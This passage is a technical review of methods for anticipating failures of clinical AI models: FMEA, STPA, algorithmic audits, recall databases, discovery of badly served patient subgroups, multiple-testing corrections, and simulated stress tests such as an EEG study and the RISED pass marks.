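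Mercolli and colleagues ask whether the product is meaningful. They defend the method because reliable data are often missing and a clinic has to direct its limited effort somewhere. That is a fair reason to use the RPN to decide what to check first, but not to use it as a forecast, because an RPN of 240 doesn't correspond to any probability. A forecaster would do better to keep the three columns separate and write the first as a range of percentages.

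The list is also limited to what the panel thinks of. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a panel can overlook. It studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based system from the MD Anderson Cancer Center that outlines organs and tumours and drafts radiotherapy plans. Experts had already analysed the system twice, listing 68 failure modes for one type of treatment and then 290 for the wider workflow. Nair's team, who all had at least three years' experience with the system, asked four language models for more. The models produced 190 suggestions. The team removed 67 duplicates and 44 that were vague or irrelevant, which left 79 that neither earlier analysis contained.

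Most of the failures listed were minor. Three had a risk priority number (RPN) above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study, and all three concerned people: users assume that the software has done the quality checks (RPN 360), everyone leaves the responsibility to somebody else (256), or nobody has the job of checking the outlines (192). Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks credible but thought their own checks made them unlikely.

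The study doesn't show that the language models were necessary, because no group of experts spent the same time looking for new failures without them. The top item also closely resembles "necessary physics QA not performed" from the second expert analysis, but Nair and colleagues count it as new because its cause is different. Still, it seems clear that the 290 entries did not cover every possible failure.

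The language models were much less useful for scoring. Their average RPN was 110, while the experts' was 36. The two rankings had a concordance index of 0.53, meaning they agreed on which of two failures was riskier about 53% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, though the paper calls the agreement modest. Nobody compared either ranking with what later happened, so we can't tell which was better.

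The experts gave biased output for specific ethnic groups a severity of 5, an occurrence of 7 and a detectability of 3, for an RPN of 105. One more point for detectability would have raised the RPN to 140, above the threshold. The 3 is reasonable for one bad outline, which a physician can see and correct, but a physician who reviews one patient at a time may never notice that the outlines are worse for one group.

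Panels also need time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in paediatric hospital care proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight. Seven of the other 11 were not completed because participants were too busy.

The most serious objection for a forecaster is that teams rarely check their scores against actual failures. Earlier studies of the Radiation Planning Assistant reported that quality checks, a simpler interface and more training reduced the risk priority numbers (RPNs). But an RPN is a panel's opinion, so the reduction shows that the panel expected fewer failures, not whether fewer occurred.

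Occurrence scores can be checked because each stands for a frequency. A failure that happens in more than 5% of cases should appear about five times or more in the first 100, but rare failures take far longer to check. If a failure has not happened in *n* uses, the upper 95% confidence limit on its frequency is roughly 3/*n*, so a hospital would need about 30,000 uses without that failure to support an occurrence score of 1.

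### Failures in which every part works

In the earlier example, a ward score rose at two in the morning and nobody read it until eight, although no step had gone wrong. An FMEA panel, which asks how each step could go wrong, might therefore record nothing.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is designed to find this kind of problem. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes its subject as unsafe interactions between components that function correctly. The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as harm to a patient. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. For every action in the diagram, they ask whether harm could follow if someone

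- leaves it out,
- takes it when they shouldn't, or takes it incorrectly,
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order,
- stops too soon or carries on too long.

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. The unsafe action on the ward, a bedside review that comes six hours late, happens because nothing alerts the team to a new score before morning. The analysts can turn this into a requirement that the hospital can test, for example that any score above 40% must reach a named nurse within 15 minutes.

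Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to doctors who use a model to make a diagnosis. They started with five actions and derived 12 unsafe ones, along with 22 scenarios that could lead to them. In one of the unsafe actions, a doctor disregards the software's advice altogether because they distrust it. In one scenario, the doctor misreads the model's explanation because it is technically correct but doesn't match how the doctor thinks about the case.

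They deliberately left out poor data and faults in the algorithm, but STPA doesn't require analysts to exclude these. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) analyzed data collection, model development and clinical use for a single machine-learning system. But its lead analyst relied on published articles and conversations with two of the people who had built the system, and the clinical use was only simulated. STPA helps analysts ask better questions than FMEA does, but they still need people who can answer them.

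FMEA can find bad interactions as well as broken parts. The three highest-scoring failures in Nair's FMEA all involved how staff interact with the software and with each other, and both this analysis and the STPA by Hagiwara and colleagues identified staff who leave the output unchecked. Nair's list also included an outdated draft of a plan, a misunderstood structure name and wrongly set user permissions, which an analysis limited to doctor and model would miss. Hagiwara and colleagues found ways for an explanation to mislead and for a doctor to trust the software too little. The two teams studied different systems and drew different boundaries around them, so some of these differences probably have little to do with the methods.

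For forecasting, the bigger difference is that STPA doesn't estimate how often a failure will happen. It can describe how the failure could happen, but the probability has to come from another source.

A plausible hazard can also lead to a poor safeguard. Hagiwara and colleagues propose warning the doctor when two methods of explaining the model's decision highlight different parts of an image. They measure agreement from 0 to 1 and treat 0.4 or less as low. On 40 images of skin lesions, agreement averaged 0.13 with a variance of 0.01, so the warning would appear on nearly every image. Their example of a case that deserves a second look scored 0.363, well above the average for those images. They did not test whether the model was wrong more often when agreement was low.

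The timing of a hazard analysis affects how well it can show a team's ability to predict failures. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes an analysis that began before the clinic had treated anyone with the system and continued through its first year of use. Continuing the analysis probably made it more useful to the clinic, but if a team adds hazards as it encounters them, the final list doesn't show how many it predicted. To measure how well it predicts failures, a team should save a dated copy of its list before treating the first patient.

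### Testing what is on the list

The medical algorithmic audit, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines a list of possible errors with tests. The auditor, who may be a developer or a clinician, considers what errors the model could make in its clinical task and what they would lead to. The auditor then looks for these errors by searching the model's known mistakes for patterns, comparing groups of patients and deliberately altering inputs. According to *Beyond ideals*, audits of this kind report the datasets, the test results, the plans for reducing risk and any changes made to the system afterwards. *Computer vision in surgery* presents the audit as a way to identify, record and respond to errors before and after a model goes into use.

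A forecaster can then replace a guess with a test. Nair's panel agreed on an occurrence score of 7 for ethnic bias, whereas an auditor would run the planner on scans from each group and count the bad outlines. But tests of the model can't cover everything on the list, such as whether anyone on the staff has the job of checking the outlines.

### Where occurrence scores should come from

The occurrence score should come from a count whenever the failure can be counted. A hospital can run the model on its own past patients to see how often the model is wrong, and check its logs to see how often blood results arrive after the model has run. For failures it has had no chance to observe, the hospital needs other hospitals' experience, but there are few public records of that.

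*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the American database of adverse events, and found 943 linked to 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. The paper warns against concluding that these two products are worse than others, since their makers may report more diligently. It also says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in its own breakdown the four largest product types make up only 82%.

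The reports also lack much of the information a forecaster would want. None gives the location of the event, and 73% don't indicate whether a health professional reported it. Both reports classified as deaths state that the death had nothing to do with the device. Above all, MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device. Ten reports could mean ten failures in 100 uses or in a million, so nobody can calculate an occurrence score from the reports.

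Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product, are better documented. Three recent analyses counted recalls of AI devices in the United States: *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025), and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

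| Analysis | AI devices | Recalls | Causes or problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices | Usage problems, for 12 of the recalled devices |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 recalls | Software design 42%, still under investigation 23%, use error 1% |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 113 recalls of 40 devices | Software issues 75% |

The two analyses measured different things, so their different findings about whether users or software are to blame don't necessarily conflict. Chen and colleagues used the root cause recorded for each recall, which comes mainly from the manufacturer. Ren and colleagues looked at the problems described for each device in adverse event reports and manufacturers' safety notices, whether or not those problems led to the recall. A confusing screen could count as a usage problem in one analysis and a software design fault in the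 other.

Neither category shows whether the learned model was at fault. The software issues in *Benefit-Risk Reporting* include lost scans and scans sent to multiple patients, which could happen with any medical software. In Ren's data, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of the standalone software. Standalone software may be safer, or its failures may be harder to see.

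A lack of reported problems is also weak evidence that a device is safe. Of Ren's 43 recalled devices, 22 had no entry in either MAUDE or the European collection of safety notices. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no reported adverse events.

The lack of a published clinical study is a useful warning sign for hospitals judging a device. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a reported study and 2.6% of those with one, but the devices also differed in other ways. After adjustment for some of these differences, devices with missing information about studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52), so the data are compatible with no difference.

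The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, so many newer devices have not had time to build up a record. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives a current total about 50% higher than Ren's 903. The 4.8% recall rate is also a share of devices, not of uses, so a hospital can't use it as an occurrence score for how often a device will miss a tumour.

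Randomised trials have a known number of patients, so they could provide failure rates. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a plan for a review that would collect the failure modes described in trials and the situations most likely to cause errors.

Reviews of individual cases can describe the failure mechanisms that databases leave out. In the AI Morbidity and Mortality proposal, Mui and colleagues classify each case by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. For the methotrexate refill described earlier, one corrective action is an automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug. A hospital could copy the whole entry into its own list of failures.

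Two reviewers classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. Their agreement is weak evidence of how the scheme would work elsewhere, because they appear to be two of the paper's authors, judging by their initials. The team also produced the cases by giving invented patient descriptions to commercial language models, so no real patients were involved. Real cases would be more informative, but to turn them into occurrence scores, a hospital would also have to count how often staff used the model.

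## Finding the groups of patients a model serves badly

A panel can list a badly served group as a hazard only if someone thinks of that group. Most subgroup testing is easy to explain but has the same limit, because developers name the groups in advance and then measure the model's performance in each. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, manufacturers' submissions to the regulator divide patients by age, sex or race, by scanner and imaging protocol, or by the type and size of the disease. A hospital might also divide them by ward.

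### What named groups miss

Checking a model's average performance by demographic group alone may miss the patients it serves badly. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited models that forecast the course of Alzheimer's disease and give a range around each forecast. The ranges contained the true value as often as intended for patients as a whole and, on average, for groups defined by sex, age, education or race. In groups at high clinical risk, the ranges contained the true value 6.1 percentage points less often than intended.

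A weakness can also disappear from the results when groups are too broad. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases in young men and older women but only 70% in older men and young women, with equal numbers of cases in all four groups. Its sensitivity is then 80% for men, for women, for the young and for the old. In practice, gaps can also be wider between groups defined by more than one trait. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that the rate at which a chest X-ray model wrongly reported "no finding" differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

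A performance gap between groups of patients sometimes has a cause other than the trait that defines the groups. Models that look for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, tend to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Olesen et al. (2024) argue in *Slicing Through Bias* that this could explain performance differences between men and women. If one sex more often has a drain in place when the X-ray is taken, the model will appear to perform better for that sex, and adding training images of the other sex may not close the gap.

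AUROC is also a risky measure for comparing groups. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. Its AUROC was 0.93 in Black patients and 0.86 in White patients. The Black patients varied more in their risk, and patients whose risks are far apart are easier to rank. Limiting the comparison to White patients with similar characteristics raised the White AUROC to 0.88 or 0.89, depending on the number of matches, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But more than half of the gap remained, and matching left far fewer White patients, which makes significance harder to reach. A forecaster comparing groups should therefore look at missed cases and false alarms as well.

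### Hidden stratification

Pneumothorax also provides the best-known example of a badly served group that nobody had named. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, so the team labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

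About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so these patients dominated the overall result. They also needed the model least, because somebody had already diagnosed and treated them, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification: a label covers several kinds of case, the model does worse on one of them, and that kind has no label of its own to reveal the difference.

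They tried three ways of finding such cases. One was to read through the errors, as the radiologist did, which depends on somebody spotting the pattern. Another was to label the subtypes in advance. In 643 hip fractures, this showed that the model's sensitivity was 98.1% overall but only 90.0% for subtle fractures. Labeling takes a lot of expert time and misses any subtype the expert leaves out.

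The third way was to let an algorithm sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax. Only 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It failed on X-rays of arms and legs, where the model recognised metal hardware much better than other abnormalities, but nearly equal shares of the cases in the two clusters had hardware (29% and 26%).

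### How an algorithm searches

Researchers now call this kind of search slice discovery, a slice being a group of patients with something in common. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average error exceeds that of the whole population by more than a chosen margin, and whose members are as alike as possible. Most searches go through four steps:

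1. Run the finished model on labelled patients who were not in its training data, and score the error of each prediction. A deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly, so it makes too few errors there to study.
2. Group the patients so that errors concentrate in some of the groups.
3. Describe each weak group in words that a clinician can check.
4. Measure the model again in patients who match the description and played no part in the search.

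With health records, the second step can use recorded features directly, for instance by trying "over 75", "has dementia" and the two together. Images don't come with such features, so a common method, Domino, uses a separate neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. It then clusters the images using these numbers, the model's predictions and, in the original version, the true labels. One setting controls how much the predictions and labels count. If they count for too little, the images in a cluster look alike, but the model may do equally well on all the clusters. If they count for too much, the clusters separate the errors, but a doctor may not see anything that the images in a cluster have in common.

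In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), who work for the medical imaging company AZmed, object to any clustering on a network's internal numbers. Networks learn to ignore differences that don't bear on the diagnosis, so a difference in image quality may vanish from those numbers even if it causes errors. Their paper instead groups X-rays by how much of the signal lies in coarse shapes and how much in fine detail. This makes the third step harder, because "an unusual balance of frequencies" gives a radiologist little to look for.

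For the third step, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) uses the reports and technical data that accompany the images. The software looks for words that are more common in a weak group than among correctly classified images with the same diagnosis. In one test, the team had planted a weakness in frontal X-rays, and the software found the word "portable". The word seemed unrelated until the team considered that portable machines take frontal views.

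### AFISP

AFISP, the algorithmic framework for identifying subgroups with performance disparities, applies these ideas to health records. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) tested it on a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate outside intensive care. They built the model to imitate one already in use, so its weaknesses may differ from the original's. They trained it at one of five Johns Hopkins hospitals and evaluated it on 60,998 stays at all five, where its AUROC was 0.986. They described the patients using 91 features, including age, sex, hospital size, route of admission and more than 80 illnesses.

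AFISP looks for the fraction α of patients whom the model serves worst. It picks the set S of values of the features W that maximises the average error, E[loss | W ∈ S], subject to P(W ∈ S) = α. It uses the average because a search for the patients with the largest individual errors would collect unlucky individuals who might have nothing in common.

The AUROC fell as α shrank, reaching 0.919 for the worst-served 5%. The team set the minimum acceptable AUROC at 0.944, the performance of a baseline model, and the worst-served 10% fell below it. They then trained a second model to tell this 10% from everyone else, using rules with at most three conditions. After dropping rules whose effect was small or not statistically significant, they had 13 groups. The table shows seven of them.

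| Group | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 60,998 | 0.986 (0.985–0.987) |
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Nonspecific lung disease and no infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |
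| Transfer from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

An analysis by age and sex would have found none of these groups. Checking one illness at a time would have found the figure of 0.91 for patients with sepsis, but not the lower figure for those who also had anaemia.

The statistical tests are less convincing than they look. The paper reports p-values below 0.0001 for all 13 groups, yet the interval for lung disease without infection includes the 0.944 threshold. The test used 100 random resamples of the same patients, probably as if each were new evidence. Subbaswamy and colleagues also skipped the fourth step, because they found and tested the groups in the same evaluation data.

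Some of the low AUROCs may also arise for the reason Ladhania and colleagues describe. Patients with sepsis and respiratory failure are nearly all very ill, so even a good model would struggle to rank them. But this doesn't explain all of the low AUROCs, because the AUROC in the anaemia and lung disease group rose when the team retrained the model with more patients from that group. The additional patients came from the four hospitals left out of the original training, so the model may have learned about those hospitals as well as about the group.

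Subbaswamy and colleagues compared AFISP with Slice Finder, which tries every combination of up to two conditions. Slice Finder went through 34,716 combinations and returned 748 groups the model served badly, including AFISP's 13. Many of the 748 contained largely the same patients, and a clinician would have to read them all. In simulated data with one such group planted, Slice Finder found it in 94.6% of trials and AFISP in 83.4%. But the planted group made up a quarter of the simulated patients, while the largest of the 13 real groups made up about 5%. Both methods would probably miss groups of a realistic size more often.

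### Searches in medical images

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a version of Domino on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They fitted 15 groups on one part of each dataset and measured the model's accuracy on another. For the X-rays, the search consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. Dividing the same images by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

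The search found a group of 738 skin lesions in which the model was right only 5% of the time. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so the model must have called at least 680 benign lesions malignant. Because the search used the model's predictions to form the groups, it may largely have gathered lesions that the model had flagged as malignant, and when a cancer is rare, most flagged lesions are benign. The group did share visual features such as colour and size, so this may not be the whole explanation. A hospital should check whether the model does worse on lesions that look like these than on other flagged lesions before it treats them as a separate failure mode.

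Real datasets don't come with a list of the groups a model serves badly, so there is nothing to check discovered groups against. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that people may define and label the attributes of the same images in very different ways. Liu and colleagues therefore planted failures in chest X-ray models and counted how many of the ten images most typical of a discovered group belonged to the planted group. Each test set had 300 images, 20% of them from the planted group.

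| Planted failure | Search using images only | Best search | No search: all errors pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model relies on tubes and other devices | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Too few lateral views in training | 62% | 91% | 30% |
| Wrong labels for 30% of positive frontal views | 67% | 74% | 67% |

The 91% came from a search of the technical data, which already had a column recording whether a view is lateral. With wrong labels, only three of the seven versions of the search beat the pooled errors. All the search results are also somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues looked at up to five groups in each run and reported the one that best matched the planted failure, whereas a hospital wouldn't know which of the five to choose.

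### Whether the groups hold up elsewhere

None of these studies reports how often a model that did badly on a group at one hospital also did badly on that group at another, which is what a forecaster would most like to know. Subbaswamy and colleagues had no data from outside their hospital network. The evidence is better for new patients from the same dataset. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) used decision trees to find groups in which clinical risk models did badly, then measured performance in the same groups in a separate test set. The two sets of estimates were highly correlated, though the strength of the correlation depended on the minimum group size the trees allowed. The groups that Bissoto and colleagues found also had large performance gaps in held-out images.

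Results across datasets are less encouraging. Halimi and colleagues trained models on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on three other collections. In each, they pooled the images with the most unusual frequencies. For two of the three findings they studied, fluid around the lung and partial lung collapse, the models did worse than usual on these images in two American collections but better than usual in a Spanish one. A prediction based only on the American results would have been in the wrong direction for Spain.

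The characteristic with the largest performance gap between groups also varies with the task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, estimated patient and image characteristics from the pictures, for use where hospitals lack records of them. The largest gap was between age groups for photographs of the retina (18.2 percentage points) and between body sites for skin lesions (50.3 points). Their retina model's balanced accuracy (the average across diagnoses) was 69.1% on pictures from handheld cameras, compared with 80.2% on the original kind of picture. They didn't report whether the same age groups did worst on the handheld pictures.

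A hospital should therefore treat a finding from elsewhere that a model serves a group of patients badly as a hypothesis to test on its own patients. This is much easier than starting a new search, because the hospital has to check one group instead of thousands.

### Small groups and many tests

Suppose a group contains 20 patients with the condition and the model detects 16. The sensitivity is 0.80, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, so the model could be poor or excellent for these patients. If it detected 160 of 200, the interval would be 0.74 to 0.85. Small groups have few cases. If 4% of patients have the condition and the group makes up 1% of admissions, a hospital needs about 50,000 admissions to get 20 cases.

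Combining attributes makes groups smaller still. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* used only race, ethnicity and sex, and left out any combination with less than 0.1% of the population. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for patients on whom similar models disagree. Its clearest result was for the broad group with cardiac diagnoses, and its estimates for smaller groups within that group were less certain.

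Testing many groups creates false alarms. If a model works equally well in 40 groups and a hospital tests each at the 5% level, on average two will look weak by chance. The apparent shortfall can be large. With 20 cases in each group and a true sensitivity of 0.80 everywhere, there is a 73% chance that at least one group shows a sensitivity of 0.60 or less, assuming the groups don't overlap. If the hospital then tested the model on new patients from that group, the sensitivity would most likely be around 0.80.

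The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 40 groups needs a p-value below 0.125%. AFISP used Holm's version, which applies this limit to the smallest p-value and slightly looser limits to the rest. Both corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm. Other methods limit the expected share of false alarms among the groups reported, which suits a search whose results people will check. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* limited this share to 1% when it compared a heart attack model's right and wrong answers on every recorded diagnosis code.

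Strict corrections for multiple testing can hide real failures. Suppose the model's sensitivity in one group is 0.60 instead of 0.80. With 20 cases, a one-sided test at the 5% level has a 58% chance of detecting the drop. At the 0.125% level, the chance falls to 13%, so the hospital would probably conclude that nothing was wrong. With 100 cases, the chance would be about 90% even at the stricter level.

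*SubROC* (2025) reduces the number of tests by searching one half of the data for groups and testing only those groups in the other half. It compares each group with 1,000 random sets of patients that have the same size and the same share of cases, and then corrects for the tests that remain. A small hospital may not have enough cases for both halves, however. It could instead pool data with similar hospitals, or report the interval and keep monitoring the group.

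### What a search cannot find

A search can only find groups that are in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that does very badly in patients with HIV. If the evaluation data contain few or no such patients, AFISP will not reveal the problem. A search can also miss a group that is in the data if nobody recorded what its members share. Before relying on a search that found no badly served groups, a hospital should compare the evaluation data with its own admissions and list the kinds of patients who are missing, because nobody knows how well the model will work for them.

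Errors in the labels are harder to notice because a model that repeats them appears to be right, as with the care-management score. Wrong labels can also be concentrated in one kind of case. In the X-rays of arms and legs that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease were originally labeled abnormal, compared with 92% of those with fractures. A radiologist had to re-examine the images to discover this.

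## Testing a model under simulated changes

A developer's data can lack some kinds of patients, and it can also lack conditions found at a new hospital, such as different scanners, a slower laboratory or other ways of coding a diagnosis. A stress test simulates these conditions. The tester alters the data of labelled patients to imitate a change, runs the unmodified model again and compares the results with those from the original data. Since the patients and their labels stay the same, any loss of accuracy comes from the alteration.

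### Building a stress test

Testers should simulate changes that happen in practice, and a hazard list is a good place to find them. A tester can delete some patients' blood results to imitate the late results in the ward score's example forecast.

Suppose deleting them lowers a patient's predicted risk by 20 percentage points. In the ten-patient example, the model correctly flagged patients 1, 2 and 4. Patients 1 and 2 stay above the 40% line, but patient 4 drops from 50% to 30%. The model now flags two of the four cases instead of three, so sensitivity falls from 75% to 50%.

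Few hospitals would lose every patient's results, so the tester should repeat the test with results missing for different shares of patients. If the results are late for a random share of patients, the expected sensitivity is as follows.

| Share of patients with late results | Expected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 40% | 65% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |

A hospital can check its logs to see how often results arrive late, then find its own forecast in the table. Testing at only one strength would not allow this, and it can also identify the wrong model as best. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers of everyday photographs, found that the ranking of models can change with the strength of an alteration, and that a single average hides these changes.

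Before running the test, the hospital should write down how large a drop in performance would stop deployment. For the ward score, it might decide not to switch the model on if sensitivity falls below 60% when results arrive late as often as they did last year. A team that sets the limit after seeing how the model performs will be tempted to choose one that the model meets.

### The Illinois EEG study

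Wagh and colleagues, the Illinois group that set out to learn "when and how" models will fail, also checked their simulations against data from a real hospital. They worked with EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. They trained their models on 1,490 recordings from Temple University Hospital and tested them on another 466. One task was to classify a recording as normal or abnormal. The other was to estimate the patient's age, because a brain that looks older than it is may be an early sign of degenerative disease.

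Each model first uses an encoder to turn ten seconds of recording into a list of numbers, and then makes a prediction from the list. The study compared three encoders:

- The fully supervised encoder is a neural network that learned everything from the labels for its task.
- The self-supervised encoder has the same design, but it first learned to recognise a stand-in for the patient's behavioural state. The researchers then froze it and trained only the final layer on the task.
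- The spectral encoder calculates the strength of the signal in seven frequency bands at each of 19 sensors.

The researchers altered the test recordings in four ways, each at three strengths, to imitate differences in equipment and recording conditions.

| Simulated change | What it imitates | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | Filters that manufacturers build into their machines | 0.5–30, 1–30 and 1–25 Hz |
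| Lower precision | Machines that store the signal less exactly | 12, 8 and 6 decimal places |
| Low-frequency noise | Poor contact between sensor and scalp | Strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 |
| Broadband noise | Random noise at all frequencies | Strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 |

They also wanted a warning sign that needs no labels, and looked for one in the encoder's output, or latent space. Each list of numbers is a point in this space. The researchers plotted the points for the original and the altered recordings together and drew lines between neighbouring points. Their integrity score is the share of lines that join an original point to an altered one:

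q = 1 − (lines between two originals + lines between two altered points) / all lines

If the alteration makes no difference to the encoder, the two sets of points mix and about half of the lines join one set to the other, so q is about 0.5. If the alteration moves all the points to a different region, no lines join the two sets and q is 0.

The real test applied the same models to adult recordings from the Pak-Emirates Military Hospital in Pakistan. The table compares these results with each model's worst result under the twelve simulated conditions.

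| | Fully supervised | Self-supervised | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal or abnormal (AUROC)** | | | |
| Temple, unaltered | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Temple, worst simulated result | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Second hospital | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| **Average error in age (years)** | | | |
| Temple, unaltered | 9.5 | 13.7 | 15.6 |
| Temple, worst simulated result | 14.1 | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Second hospital | 12.4 | 17.5 | 17.7 |

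For the two weaker classifiers, the worst simulated AUROC was close to the real one at the second hospital, but for the best classifier it was much too high. The strongest simulated noise lowered that classifier's AUROC by 0.06, while the move to the second hospital lowered it by 0.20. A buyer who relied on the simulations would have expected this classifier to stay well ahead of the self-supervised model, but at the second hospital the two had the same AUROC.

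On the age task, by contrast, the simulations overestimated how much the best model's performance would drop and greatly underestimated the drop for the other two. The self-supervised model's error rose by at most 0.3 years in the simulations but by 3.7 years at the second hospital. These figures don't support Wagh and colleagues' claim that the real drop in performance was proportional to the drop in their experiments.

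The label-free measures did no better. The strongest broadband noise pushed the integrity score to 0, yet the best classifier still had an AUROC of 0.86, higher than the other two achieved on unaltered recordings. Between the two hospitals, the self-supervised encoder had the best integrity score. Its classifier also lost the least AUROC, which fits. But the same frozen encoder fed the age model whose error rose by more years than any other's, so one score went with both the smallest loss and the largest. (Comparing the hospitals in this way also requires recordings from the second one, though no labels.)

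The researchers also repeated each prediction 20 times with random parts of the model switched off, and measured how closely the results agreed. The best classifier's agreement index was 0.99 at Temple, 0.94 under the strongest noise and 0.97 at the second hospital. Someone using the index to detect failures would have been more concerned about the noise than about the second hospital, where the model did much worse. A later section covers a separate use of the same idea, scoring the uncertainty of single predictions.

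The simulations varied only recording conditions and held the meaning of a given signal fixed, which may be why they missed so much. The patients in Pakistan may have had different illnesses or been asleep more often, and the doctors there may have used different criteria for calling a recording abnormal. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Three models, two tasks and one pair of hospitals are enough to show that a model can pass a reasonable set of simulations and then lose three times as much accuracy as the worst of them suggested, but too few to show how often this happens. Even if the simulations had ranked the three models correctly, a random order would be right one time in six. The good matches for the weaker classifiers are also less impressive than they look, because nobody had said beforehand that the worst of the twelve simulated results was the forecast.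 For the spectral classifier, those results ranged from an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.78.

### RISED and its pass marks

Stating the forecast beforehand is easier with fixed pass marks, and *RISED* supplies a set of them. The name stands for the five dimensions in the table, which also gives the results for Diabetes 130, a dataset of 99,492 hospital encounters from 1999 to 2008. The model, built for the demonstration, predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.636. ("Sensitivity" in this framework means sensitivity to the choice of threshold, not the share of cases that a model catches.)

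| Dimension | Main measure | Pass mark | Diabetes 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Average share of decisions that flip when inputs change slightly | Below 5% | 0.04%, pass |
| Inclusivity | AUROC gap between the best- and worst-served groups | At most 0.05 | 0.262, fail |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of decisions that flip when the threshold moves | At most 10% | 49.1%, fail |
| Equity | Correlation between predicted risk and clinical need | Not part of the verdict | 0.149 or 0.762, depending on the measure of need |
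| Deployability | Time to score all the test patients | At most 500 ms | 6.6 ms, pass |

The verdict depends on both the estimate and its 95% confidence interval. A model passes if the whole interval is on the right side of the mark and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. If the interval includes the mark, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more patients. On Diabetes 130, the AUROC gap had an interval from 0.110 to 0.346, so the model clearly failed. On an artificial dataset, a gap of 0.059 with an interval from 0.042 to 0.066 was inconclusive. The rule is sensible because a small hospital can't pass a model merely by testing it on too few patients to detect a problem.

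The 49.1% is less alarming than it sounds, because the standard test moves the threshold from 50% to as low as 10% and as high as 90%. If a model's predicted risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, lowering its threshold from 50% to 10% changes 40% of its decisions. The model then fails however accurate it is, even though a lower threshold is supposed to flag more patients. A hospital would learn more by testing only the thresholds it might use.

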